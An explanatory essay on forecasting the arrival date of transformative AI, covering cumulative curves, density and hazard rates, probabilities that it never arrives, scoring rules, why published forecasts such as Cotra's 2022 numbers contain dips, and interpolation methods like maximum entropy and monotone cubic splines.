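# Turning a few stated probabilities into a full probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI

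## What a forecast of an arrival date consists of

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so forecasters give probabilities, usually only a few, such as 10% by one year and 50% by another. Anyone who wants the probability for a different year has to fill in the rest of the curve, which can add things the forecaster never believed. Some published forecasts, drawn as curves, have shown a dip, a run of years in which arrival looks oddly unlikely compared with the years on either side. Deciding whether such a dip reflects the forecaster's beliefs or the way the curve was drawn requires a few definitions, starting with the event being forecast.

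### The milestones

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgment, and added a longer definition that an AI technology can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of all wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or it could drive the transition directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short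 definition still misunderstand it.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about human-level performance instead, and the definition has become stricter. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same term but required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both HLMI and FAOL, it told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so machines that could do the work would count even if no one used them.

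Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no standard definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Some forecasters expect change to come through automated research, so they watch for earlier events inside AI companies. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) includes the arrival of an Automated Coder, which replaces a project's entire coding staff, and of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes all its human researchers obsolete.

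Forecasts for these milestones aren't interchangeable. Karnofsky thought that HLMI in the older sense would probably count as TAI, but that TAI might well come without HLMI. A forecaster who was certain that HLMI would count as TAI would have to make TAI at least as probable as HLMI by every date.

### Four ways to read one curve

Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. Plotted against time, F is the cumulative curve, or CDF.

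Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, gives TAI a 10% chance by the start of 2032, 40% by the start of 2042 and 60% by the start of 2062. Join those points with straight lines, beginning from zero in 2027. (There are better ways to join them, but straight lines keep the arithmetic easy.)

The density f(t) = F′(t) is the slope of the cumulative curve, or the probability per year at a given date. The curve rises 30 percentage points between 2032 and 2042, so the density there is 3% a year.

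The hazard rate h is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

A quantile is the date at which F reaches a given probability. F reaches 25% at the 25% quantile and 50% at the 50% quantile, or median.

| Start of | Cumulative curve F | Density f | Hazard rate h | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 2% a year | 2.1% a year | 6% |
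| 2037 | 25% | 3% a year | 4.0% a year | 25% |
| 2052 | 50% | 1% a year | 2.0% a year | 50% (median) |

Density and hazard are easy to confuse, but one can change while the other stays constant. From 2032 to 2042 the density stays at 3% while the hazard climbs from 3.3% to 5%, because the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived is shrinking. A forecaster who thinks "the risk is about the same every year until it happens" is assuming a constant hazard. The cumulative probability is then 1 − e^(−ht), where h is the hazard and t is the number of years from now, and it rises more slowly each year.

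The invented forecaster's density falls abruptly from 3% to 1% per year at the start of 2042. Her answers do imply a decline, since they give an average yearly probability of 3% over the ten years before 2042 and 1% over the twenty years after. But the decline is abrupt only because her answers were joined with straight lines, and she never said that anything would change on that date.

### What coherent answers leave open

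Some sets of answers can't fit any probability curve. Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, and the probability by a later date can't be lower than the probability by an earlier one, since whatever has arrived by 2032 has also arrived by 2042. The probabilities for periods that don't overlap can't add up to more than 1.

There is also a condition on the form of the question. A fixed-year question names a year and asks for the probability by then; a fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for the year. Both ask about the same curve, so the answers have to match. If the invented forecaster says 40% by 2042, and then names 2055 when someone asks for the year by which she'd reach 40%, at least one answer is wrong as a report of what she believes. (Surveys of AI researchers do get different answers from the two forms.)

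Her three original answers pass all of these tests but still leave a lot undecided. By the start of 2037 her probability could be anything from 10% to 40%. Her median could fall anywhere between 2042 and 2062. After 2062 her curve could jump to 100% or never rise again.

A few more answers still don't determine the whole distribution. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagines an expert who gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.6745 and 0.6745, which are the quartiles of the standard normal distribution. A normal distribution fits all three values exactly, but so do a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, and infinitely many others. The choice among them matters far from the median. The normal puts about 0.1% of its probability above 3, while the Cauchy puts about 7% there.

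Gosling then adds the 10% and 90% quantiles, which would separate the two if the expert's answers were exact. But he supposes that each stated percentile may be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by 0.05. He concludes that, with errors that large, practically any symmetric single-peaked distribution could still fit. His example doesn't involve dates, and arrival forecasts are rarely symmetric, but there is little reason to expect people to be more precise about the 2060s than about the quantities in an ordinary expert interview.

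### The chance that it never happens

Unlike a textbook cumulative curve, the curve for an arrival date can stay below 1 forever, because the milestone may be impossible, civilization may collapse first, or people may decide never to build it. If the probability that it never arrives is 20%, the curve levels off at 80%, and the forecast has no 90% quantile.

Müller and Bostrom allowed for the possibility that HLMI never arrives. They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and respondents could give any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Two of the 170 respondents ticked the box at 10%, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%. Ticking it at 90% is a coherent answer, and it means a more than 10% chance that HLMI never comes. But Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they left them out of the medians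 as well as the means, the late end of the forecast looks earlier than it should. The reported median for 90% was 2075, and the people who gave that year or an earlier one would then be half of the 142 who named a year, but only about 42% of all 170.

The Forecasting Research Institute splits the question in two for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The spring 2026 survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then, supposing that they did, in which year. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts' forecasts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

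The "median 2050" therefore describes only the futures in which the panel comes to agree before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median for the whole forecast somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the panelists' own products. The 20% not assigned to dates before 2100 includes both "after 2100" and "never", and these answers can't be used to separate the two.

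Platforms with a fixed range of dates also leave some probability beyond the end of the range. In an early-2025 snapshot of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put 1.7% of its probability beyond December 2199, the last available date.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many forecasts deliberately exclude part of the uncertainty. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues included the same assumption in their HLMI question but not in their FAOL question, so the two results would differ in meaning even if the milestones were identical. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

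To get from a conditional forecast to a plain one, a reader needs two more numbers: the probability that the condition holds, and the forecast for the case where it fails. With C for "no war, ban or slowdown",

F(t) = P(C) × F(t | C) + P(not C) × F(t | not C)

Suppose someone gives TAI a 40% chance of arriving by 2042 if nothing interrupts progress and a 10% chance if something does, and puts the chance of an interruption at 15%. Their unconditional forecast is 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 10%, or 35.5%.

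The condition also needs an end date, which question writers often leave out. A war in 2050 can't delay an AI that arrived in 2035, so "no disruption before the milestone" and "no disruption this century" are different assumptions. Two respondents who share every belief about AI could give different answers because they read the wording differently.

### When time passes and nothing happens

A forecast ages. If the invented forecaster reaches the start of 2032 and TAI hasn't come, the 10% she had placed on the years before that is gone, and she has to spread it over the possibilities that remain. For any later date t, her new probability is

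(F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

Her 40% by 2042 becomes (40 − 10) / 90, or 33%. Using the straight-line curve, her median moves from 2052 to 2057, so after five years TAI is still 25 years away at the median. Consistency requires this shift here, though people sometimes mock forecasts for receding in this way.

The hazard rates don't change, since the update divides the density and the remaining probability by the same number. They are therefore a convenient way to store a forecast that will be used for years. But the probability that TAI never arrives rises as time passes without it. Suppose the forecaster splits the 40% she has left after 2062 evenly between "later" and "never". If 2062 passes without TAI, her probability of "never" rises from 20% to 50%, even though she has no new argument for it.

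The passage of time alone can only lower the probability that the event arrives by a fixed date. If a forecaster's probability of arrival by 2030 goes up while the event still hasn't happened, the cause is new evidence, a change of mind or a looser definition. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast because of new evidence. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group moved to 2027 after the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up.

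### Who needs the whole curve

Some decisions require only one point on the curve. To decide whether AI risk deserved to be a funding priority, Karnofsky relied on a probability of at least 10% that TAI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. His argument did not depend on the shape of the curve before or after that date.

Planning also requires probabilities for dates the invented forecaster wasn't asked about. Suppose a research program will deliver its results at the start of 2037 and is useless once TAI exists. Her three answers imply only that its chance of finishing in time is between 60% and 90%. Connecting her answers with straight lines gives 75%. A funder who uses that figure is relying partly on her answers and partly on the choice of straight lines.

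Combining forecasts has a similar problem. If one person gives probabilities for 2032 and 2042 and another gives the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, there may be no year for which both have given a probability. Grace and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. The combined forecast therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curves as well as on the answers.

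Then there is scoring. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty from reporting what they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review two strictly proper rules that suit dates. If the event arrives at date y, the logarithmic score is

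−log f(y)

and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for dates before the arrival and 1 from then on. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the moment of arrival. The CRPS compares the entire cumulative curve with the step that the world turned out to draw; it amounts to scoring a yes-or-no forecast for every date and adding up the squared errors.

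If TAI arrives at the start of 2037, straight lines between the invented forecaster's answers give her a density of 3% a year at that date and a logarithmic score (in natural logs) of 3.5. If the curve from 2032 to 2042 instead rises by 1% a year for eight years and 11% a year for the last two, it still passes through all three of her answers. Her beliefs and answers are the same, but her logarithmic score worsens to 4.6, and her CRPS, counted from 2027 to 2062, worsens from 7.5 to 8.3.

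The CRPS is also hard to apply to arrival dates. Waghmare and Ziegel define it for distributions with a finite mean, and a forecast that gives some probability to the event never happening doesn't have one. If the curve levels off at 80% and the event happens, every later year adds a squared error of 0.04, so the sum is infinite. Anyone scoring such a forecast has to stop the sum at some date, such as the 2062 cutoff used here. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that different proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

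## Published personal forecasts and the dips in them

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave new probabilities for the arrival of TAI: roughly 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her previous forecast, from 2020, had a median of about 2050. It was based on a report that estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model, starting from how much the human brain does. By 2022 she had also lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of machine learning research and engineering, because that would speed up AI progress manyfold and the rest would follow soon after.

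Cotra gave a fifth number in passing. She wrote that her probability now rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and about 2050, to show that her forecast had become more concentrated. When that 10% is included with the other four numbers, the forecast has a dip. The table counts time from mid-2022 and uses the midpoint of each year.

| Period | Probability added | Average yearly probability | Average hazard rate |
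|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 points | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5 points | 1.25% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 points | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 points | 3.75% | 6.6% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 points | 1% | 2.2% |

Readers quickly noticed the dip between 2026 and 2030. One graphed the numbers, assuming a constant probability per year within each period, and called the dip unjustified. Another called the sequence of 10%, then 5%, then 20% "really weird". Both thought the 2026 estimate should change. The first suggested lowering it to 5%. The second suggested keeping the 10% but moving it to 2027.5 or 2028, reasoning that Cotra seemed to have thought less about 2026 than about 2030 and 2036.

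The dip was already in her numbers. It didn't come from the straight lines that join her points on the graph, though some ways of drawing a curve do add dips.

### When the numbers force a dip

Take the date of the forecast as the starting point, with a probability of zero, and call the stated probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, for the dates t₁, t₂ and so on. The average yearly probability over each period is

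aᵢ = (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)

Call a curve single-peaked if its density never falls before some date and never rises after it. A single-peaked curve through all the stated points exists exactly when the averages rise and then fall. (Ties are fine, and so is a list that only rises or only falls.)

Connecting the stated cumulative probabilities with straight lines makes the density in each period equal to that period's average. If the averages rise and then fall, the density therefore does too, which proves one direction of the claim. The forecaster can assign the probability left over after the last date to "never", or spread it so thinly that the density stays below the last average.

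For the other direction, suppose the averages don't rise and then fall. Then somewhere in the list there is a period with a lower average than some earlier period and some later one. Now take any curve through the points. Its density can't be below average throughout a period, and it can't be above average throughout one either. So there is a date x in the earlier period where the density is at least that period's average, a date y in the low period where it is at most the low average, and a date z in the later period where it is at least the later average. That gives

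f(x) > f(y) and f(y) < f(z), with x before y and y before z

which is a dip. The argument used nothing about the curve except that it passes through the points, so every such curve has one.

Cotra's density must be at least 2.5% a year at some time before mid-2026, at most 1.25% at some time in the next four years, and at least 3.3% at some time between 2030 and 2036. A smoother curve that matches the same probabilities would therefore still have the dip. The dip also remains however one reads "by 2026". If it means the start of the year and the later dates shift with it, the first average rises to 2.9%; if it means the end, the average falls to 2.2%.

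The same argument works for hazard rates. The average hazard between two dates is ln((1 − pᵢ₋₁) / (1 − pᵢ)) divided by the number of years, which again depends only on the stated numbers. Her average hazard goes from 2.6% to 1.4% to 4.5% a year, so the hazard also dips on every curve through her points.

A forecast needs at least three stated probabilities to fail this test, since one or two can always fit a single peak. A forecast that fails can still be coherent. Cotra's probabilities rise with time and stay below 100%, and someone could believe that the late 2020s were less promising than the years on either side. If she didn't believe that, at least one of her numbers was inaccurate. Removing the 10% eliminates the dip, leaving averages of 1.9%, 3.3%, 3.75% and 1%.

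### How little it takes to remove it

All five of her numbers are multiples of five. If she was rounding to the nearest 5%, then "10%" covers anything from 7.5% to 12.5% and "15%" anything from 12.5% to 17.5%. The periods before and after mid-2026 are both four years long, so the dip disappears if the probability by 2026 is at most half the probability by 2030. For example, beliefs of 8% and 16% would produce no dip, and they round to the 10% and 15% she published.

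Rounding could therefore have produced the dip, but it may not have, because 12% and 13% also round to her published numbers and would mean a much deeper dip.

For longer lists, this check takes a small computation. If a given period contains the peak, the averages must rise up to it and fall after it. These requirements are linear inequalities in the probabilities, so a standard linear program can test whether some set of numbers within the rounding ranges satisfies them. The computation runs this test once for each period that could contain the peak.

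The possible repairs have different consequences:

| Change | Average 2022–2026 | Average 2026–2030 | Average 2030–2036 | Chance by 2030 if none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.25% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 7.5% by 2026 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 5% by 2026 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| 10% moved to 2028 (straight line until then) | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| 20% by 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.1% |

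The last column gives the probability that TAI arrives in the next four years if it hasn't arrived by mid-2026. With the numbers as stated, this is (15 − 10) / 90, or 5.6%. Lowering the 2026 figure to 5% makes it (15 − 5) / 95, or 10.5%. That change is well within the imprecision of the original forecast, yet it nearly doubles the result. The commenter who proposed it similarly said that when timelines are very short, even small shifts can affect what people should do.

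Keeping the 10% chance of TAI by 2026 implies a 20% chance by 2030, though nobody proposed that figure. One reader objected that it felt wrong to adjust the numbers if that meant losing track of the intuition behind the 10%. The objection seems right to me as a matter of method. The test can show that at least one number has to change, but only the forecaster can say which number she holds most firmly.

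Cotra replied that, coherence aside, the 10% now looked a bit too high to her. She was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but said an intuition like that was "likely to change quickly from day to day". She had also said that her 2020 numbers would have come out meaningfully different on other days or with other framings. Her original text hints that she had no lull in mind, since she described the yearly probability between 2030 and 2036 as smaller at first and larger later.

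### Reasons a forecast might really be uneven

The drop after 2040, from 3.75% a year to 1%, also bothered readers. One commenter calculated that if TAI hadn't arrived by 2040, Cotra's numbers implied only a 20% chance of it arriving in the next ten years, and said their own figure would be much higher.

Part of that drop would occur even with a constant hazard, because the density falls as the remaining probability shrinks, and only half remains by 2040. If the hazard had stayed at its 2036–2040 level of 6.6% a year, the probability of arrival would have averaged 2.4% a year over the 2040s, and the chance of arrival in that decade, given none before, would have been 48%. The rest of the drop, from 2.4% to 1% a year, needs another explanation.

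Cotra had a reason for the dip in her forecast. Spending on training large models was rising fast in 2022 because it was still low. While that lasted, each year would add a lot of computation and therefore a lot of probability. But if the boom didn't produce TAI, it would eventually end. She thought that at some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training, further increases would be hard, and the probability would grow more slowly. A stretch of high yearly probability followed by a longer stretch of low probability was therefore not obviously a bad sign. She added that her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more.

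The commenter agreed that growth would slow, but answered that one would have to be pretty sure it would slow right around 2040 to get such a sharp drop. Suppose the density is 3.75% a year until growth slows, at date S, and 1% a year afterwards. For someone who doesn't know S, the density is

f(t) = 3.75% × P(S > t) + 1% × P(S ≤ t)

If S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2035 and 2045, the density declines over ten years, passing 2.4% in 2040, rather than dropping suddenly.

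Later events support the commenter's view. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) put the industry's capital spending on AI for that year at perhaps $600 billion. That covers data centers for every use, not only training, but it is far more than the figure of tens of billions for the 2040s. Wiblin also expects a slowdown, but much sooner and for a different reason. AI companies have been growing partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, computers and games, and by 2030 they're on track to use a huge fraction of total production. After that they can't expand as quickly. A hump followed by a slower stretch is still plausible, but the expected date of the slowdown has moved earlier by a decade or more in four years, so a forecast that dated it firmly to 2040 would have been overconfident.

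None of this supports the dip between 2026 and 2030, because a boom that ends gives only one peak. Only one reader defended the dip directly, by asking whether much of the growth in computing power would hit its limits before 2026. If so, higher yearly probabilities until then would be reasonable, at least if computing power was the main constraint. This explains why the density might fall in 2026, but not why it should rise above its earlier level after 2030.

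A better argument for two peaks would start from two routes to TAI. Existing methods might succeed soon, or they might fail and TAI would have to wait for something new. Averaging over these possibilities can produce a real dip, but only if the forecaster is fairly sure about the timing of each. The average of two equally likely bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread has two peaks only when their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. With centers at 2025 and 2038, the standard deviation would have to be less than 6.5 years. If a forecaster believes something like this and says so, the dip is part of the forecast.

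### Personal forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts mostly concern milestones inside AI companies. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of that year, with AIs supplying all the ideas and doing all the work. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. Within weeks, new models exceeded her predictions for software tasks. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that 10% felt about right again. She thought full automation was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026.

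Cotra also forecasts a weaker milestone called parity. AI reaches parity in a field when firing all the humans who work there would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. Her median for parity in AI research was early 2030, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Her median for parity in the production of AI, including chips and power plants, was mid-2032. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years.

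These numbers describe different events, so they can't go on one curve, but they do constrain each other. Full automation implies research parity, so her probability of parity by the end of 2026 had to be at least 10%. Over the ten months that remained, that is at least 12 percentage points a year. At most 40 points are left for 2027 to early 2030, or about 13 a year. If her 2026 parity figure was much above 10%, her probability density for parity fell after 2026.

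Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, put research parity at 30% by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Counted from spring 2026, that is about 11 percentage points a year until the end of 2028 and about 9 a year from then to the median. With only two points, the forecast is bound to pass the test. Greenblatt said his views had moved noticeably within the previous week, but he still expected to forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, and he added that "it's nice to have a smooth curve". Cotra's 2022 numbers illustrate why one might avoid rounding, but avoiding it can't help with beliefs that change from week to week. In a comment on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt compared his views with those of two of its authors, but later withdrew the comparison after looking more closely at his own numbers.

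He also warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate the time between two milestones. His medians for research parity and for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and those chances together push the later median back.

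One of Greenblatt's earlier forecasts has enough points to fail the test, and it narrowly does. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, concerns "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields and able to work on their own for days or weeks. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance by early 2027. He said that if AI were already tripling the speed of research engineers by June 2026, his forecast would be perhaps 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031.

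He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. Counting from the start of July 2026, the averages are then 18%, 8.6% and 10% a year, with a dip in the middle period. Raising the 25% to just over 26% removes the dip. So does his more generous reading of "early 2027" as the first half of the year, which gives 15%, 10% and 10%. He said he had thought less about this milestone than about others. The dip is therefore poor evidence that he holds a specific view about 2028.

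Daniel Kokotajlo publishes full probability curves. In the first half of 2026, his curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10% quantile was 2027, and the 90% quantile came after 2050. The curve puts 28% in the American presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Counted from spring 2026, the averages for the three terms are about 10%, 8.75% and 3.25% a year, so there is no dip. The current term has less total probability than the next but a higher yearly average, because it had less than three years left.

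The forecasts have very long tails, which no one could guess from the medians alone. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% quantiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

### Simulated curves, adjusted by hand

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress, rather than from a few stated probabilities. The forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. The program draws a value for each input, calculates when the milestone arrives, and repeats this many times. The cumulative probability at a given date is the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived by then.

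*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) includes a simplified version with three inputs. The first is how much AI speeds up coding now, for which Kokotajlo's median is 2 times. The second is how long the speed-up minus one takes to double, which he puts at five months. The third is the speed-up at which an Automated Coder exists, 20 times. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

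The long right tail comes partly from the doubling time. Halving it makes the milestone arrive about 11 months sooner, while doubling it delays the milestone by 21 months. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason in reply to a reader, which is that in the full model, computing power and the human workforce grow more slowly the further out one projects. A run that doesn't reach the milestone in the early years therefore tends to reach it much later.

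The full model now estimates the requirements for an Automated Coder in three ways, based on coding speed-up, company revenue, and METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the final curve is the weighted average. If the methods gave very different results, the average could have several peaks, and the dips between them would reflect the differences between methods. Kokotajlo found that the methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors concede that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

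None of the three authors treats the model's output as final. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had already combined two simulations with other considerations, such as geopolitics, in an "all-things-considered" forecast. The model then gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland said 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate, and he still adds time for the same reason, though less of it. Kokotajlo made the 2026 output for the Automated Coder a little more confident and a month earlier. The AI Futures Project quotes Lifland's guess that, beyond the model's inputs, the biggest reason the two differ was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents would reach that level.

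With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found that too confident and lowered the numbers to 60% and 80%. Both forecasts put about 20 percentage points between those dates. But if the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by January 2030, the model's forecast implies about a 67% chance that it will arrive in the next five years, while Halstead's implies 50%.

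To carry the change over to later milestones, he reweighted the simulated runs to match his own distribution for the Automated Coder. The smoothness of the result depends on how much of that distribution he specified. If he had used only the 60% and the 80%, runs that arrive before 2030 would count for about 0.86 of their original weight, runs from 2030 to 2035 would keep theirs, and later runs would count double. The density would then double abruptly at the start of 2035, leaving a dip just before it. His two numbers don't require that dip, since they average about 17% a year from mid-2026 to 2030 and 4% a year from 2030 to 2035.

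## Drawing a curve through the stated points

Many curves fit a forecaster's stated points, so drawing one requires a rule for choosing among them. The rule sometimes determines whether the forecast has a dip.

### Straight lines and maximum entropy

Joining the invented forecaster's points (10% by 2032, 40% by 2042 and 60% by 2062) with straight lines gives a density of 2% a year until 2032, then 3% until 2042 and 1% until 2062. The density jumps at the dates she was asked about. If someone had asked her about 2035 instead of 2032, the first jump would have been in 2035.

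There is nevertheless a serious argument for straight lines. The entropy of a density is

H = −∫ f(t) ln f(t) dt

and it is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that, given partial information, one should use the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information.

To find it, take one period of length w in which the density averages a. The function −x ln x is concave (its graph bends downward), so its average over the period can't exceed its value at the average density. Therefore

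−∫ f ln f dt ≤ −w a ln a

with equality only when f is constant. The stated points fix the average in each period and nothing else, so each period can have its own maximum. The density is then constant within every period, which means straight lines on the cumulative curve.

Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Distributions between Upper and Lower Bounds*, shows that maximizing any measure that sums a concave function of the probabilities gives the same answer as maximizing entropy, because the proof uses only the function's concavity. Minimizing the length of the curve also gives this answer, since the shortest path through a set of points is made of straight lines. Beyer (2015), in *Minimizing the CDF Path Length*, proposes path length as an alternative to entropy when the range is bounded.

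Bajgiran, Mardikoraem and Soofi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions with Quantile Information*, favor the maximum-entropy curve because it adds no information that the expert didn't give. But which curve that is depends on the scale used for time, because, as they note, entropy changes when one transforms the variable. Spreading probability evenly over years joins the stated points with straight lines, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time gives a different curve, and the maximum-entropy principle doesn't determine which scale to use.

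They also prove that if all survey respondents give probabilities for the same years, averaging their answers and then drawing straight lines produces the same curve as drawing each person's lines and averaging the curves. This works because a straight-line value is a weighted average of the two stated probabilities around it. Monotone cubic curves, described below, don't have this property.

The argument for straight lines fails after the last stated point. The invented forecaster puts the remaining 40% after 2062. Spread evenly over B years, that 40% contributes 0.4 ln(B/0.4) to the entropy, which grows without limit as B increases. Entropy therefore has no maximum on an unbounded range, and the analyst has to supply an end date or more information, such as a mean. If the mean within a period is known as well as the period's probability, the density there becomes exponential instead of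 constant. *Tuning Parameter-Free Nonparametric Density Estimation from Tabulated Summary Data* (2022) applies maximum entropy to income tables and gets a density made of exponential pieces.

An end date can create a dip in the density. If the forecaster's remaining 40% has to fit between 2062 and 2100, the density there is 1.05% a year, slightly more than the 1% before it, so the 2040s and 2050s become a dip. To avoid this, she would need to set the end date at 2102 or later, or assign some probability to "never".

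### Monotone cubic curves

The usual way to remove the jumps is to draw a cubic polynomial in each period and make the slopes agree where two periods meet. An ordinary cubic spline does this, but it can overshoot and then fall, which would mean a negative density. In 1980 Fritsch and Carlson worked out which slopes keep a cubic rising. *Piecewise Monotone Interpolation*, from the Python library splines, describes the resulting procedure. It first gives each stated point a provisional slope, usually that of the parabola through the point and its two neighbors. It then reduces any slope that is more than three times the smaller of the average slopes in the periods on either side. Finally, it draws the one cubic in each period that matches the end points and their slopes.

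The slope at a point is the density there. If a period has average a and end densities m₀ and m₁, the density a fraction s of the way through is

f(s) = m₀(1 − 4s + 3s²) + m₁(3s² − 2s) + 6a·s(1 − s)

Halfway through the interval, the density is 1.5a − (m₀ + m₁)/4. The average is fixed, so higher densities at the ends mean a lower density in the middle. If both ends are at the limit of 3a, the density in the middle is zero.

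A later version, PCHIP, sets the slope at each interior point to a weighted harmonic mean of the two neighboring averages. If the periods are equally long and the averages are a and b, the slope is 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the smaller average. The scientific library SciPy uses this version. According to its documentation, the second derivative may jump at the stated points, so the density is continuous but can have kinks.

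A forecaster might give 5% by year 10, 10% by year 20 and 30% by year 30. The average yearly probabilities in the three decades are 0.5%, 0.5% and 2%, so a single-peaked curve exists that matches these probabilities. The table shows the density that several methods produce, in percent per year.

| Method | Year 0 | Year 10 | Lowest in years 10–20 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | jumps from 0.5 to 2 |
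| Harmonic-mean slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Fritsch–Carlson with parabola slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Hyman | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

With harmonic-mean slopes, the density is 0.5% at year 10, reaches a minimum of 0.40% a little after year 13, and rises only to about 0.43% by year 15. Hyman's 1983 method starts with the slopes of an ordinary cubic spline and reduces only those that break the limit. None does here, so the method leaves the spline unchanged. The spline's density falls by three quarters over the first decade before rising again.

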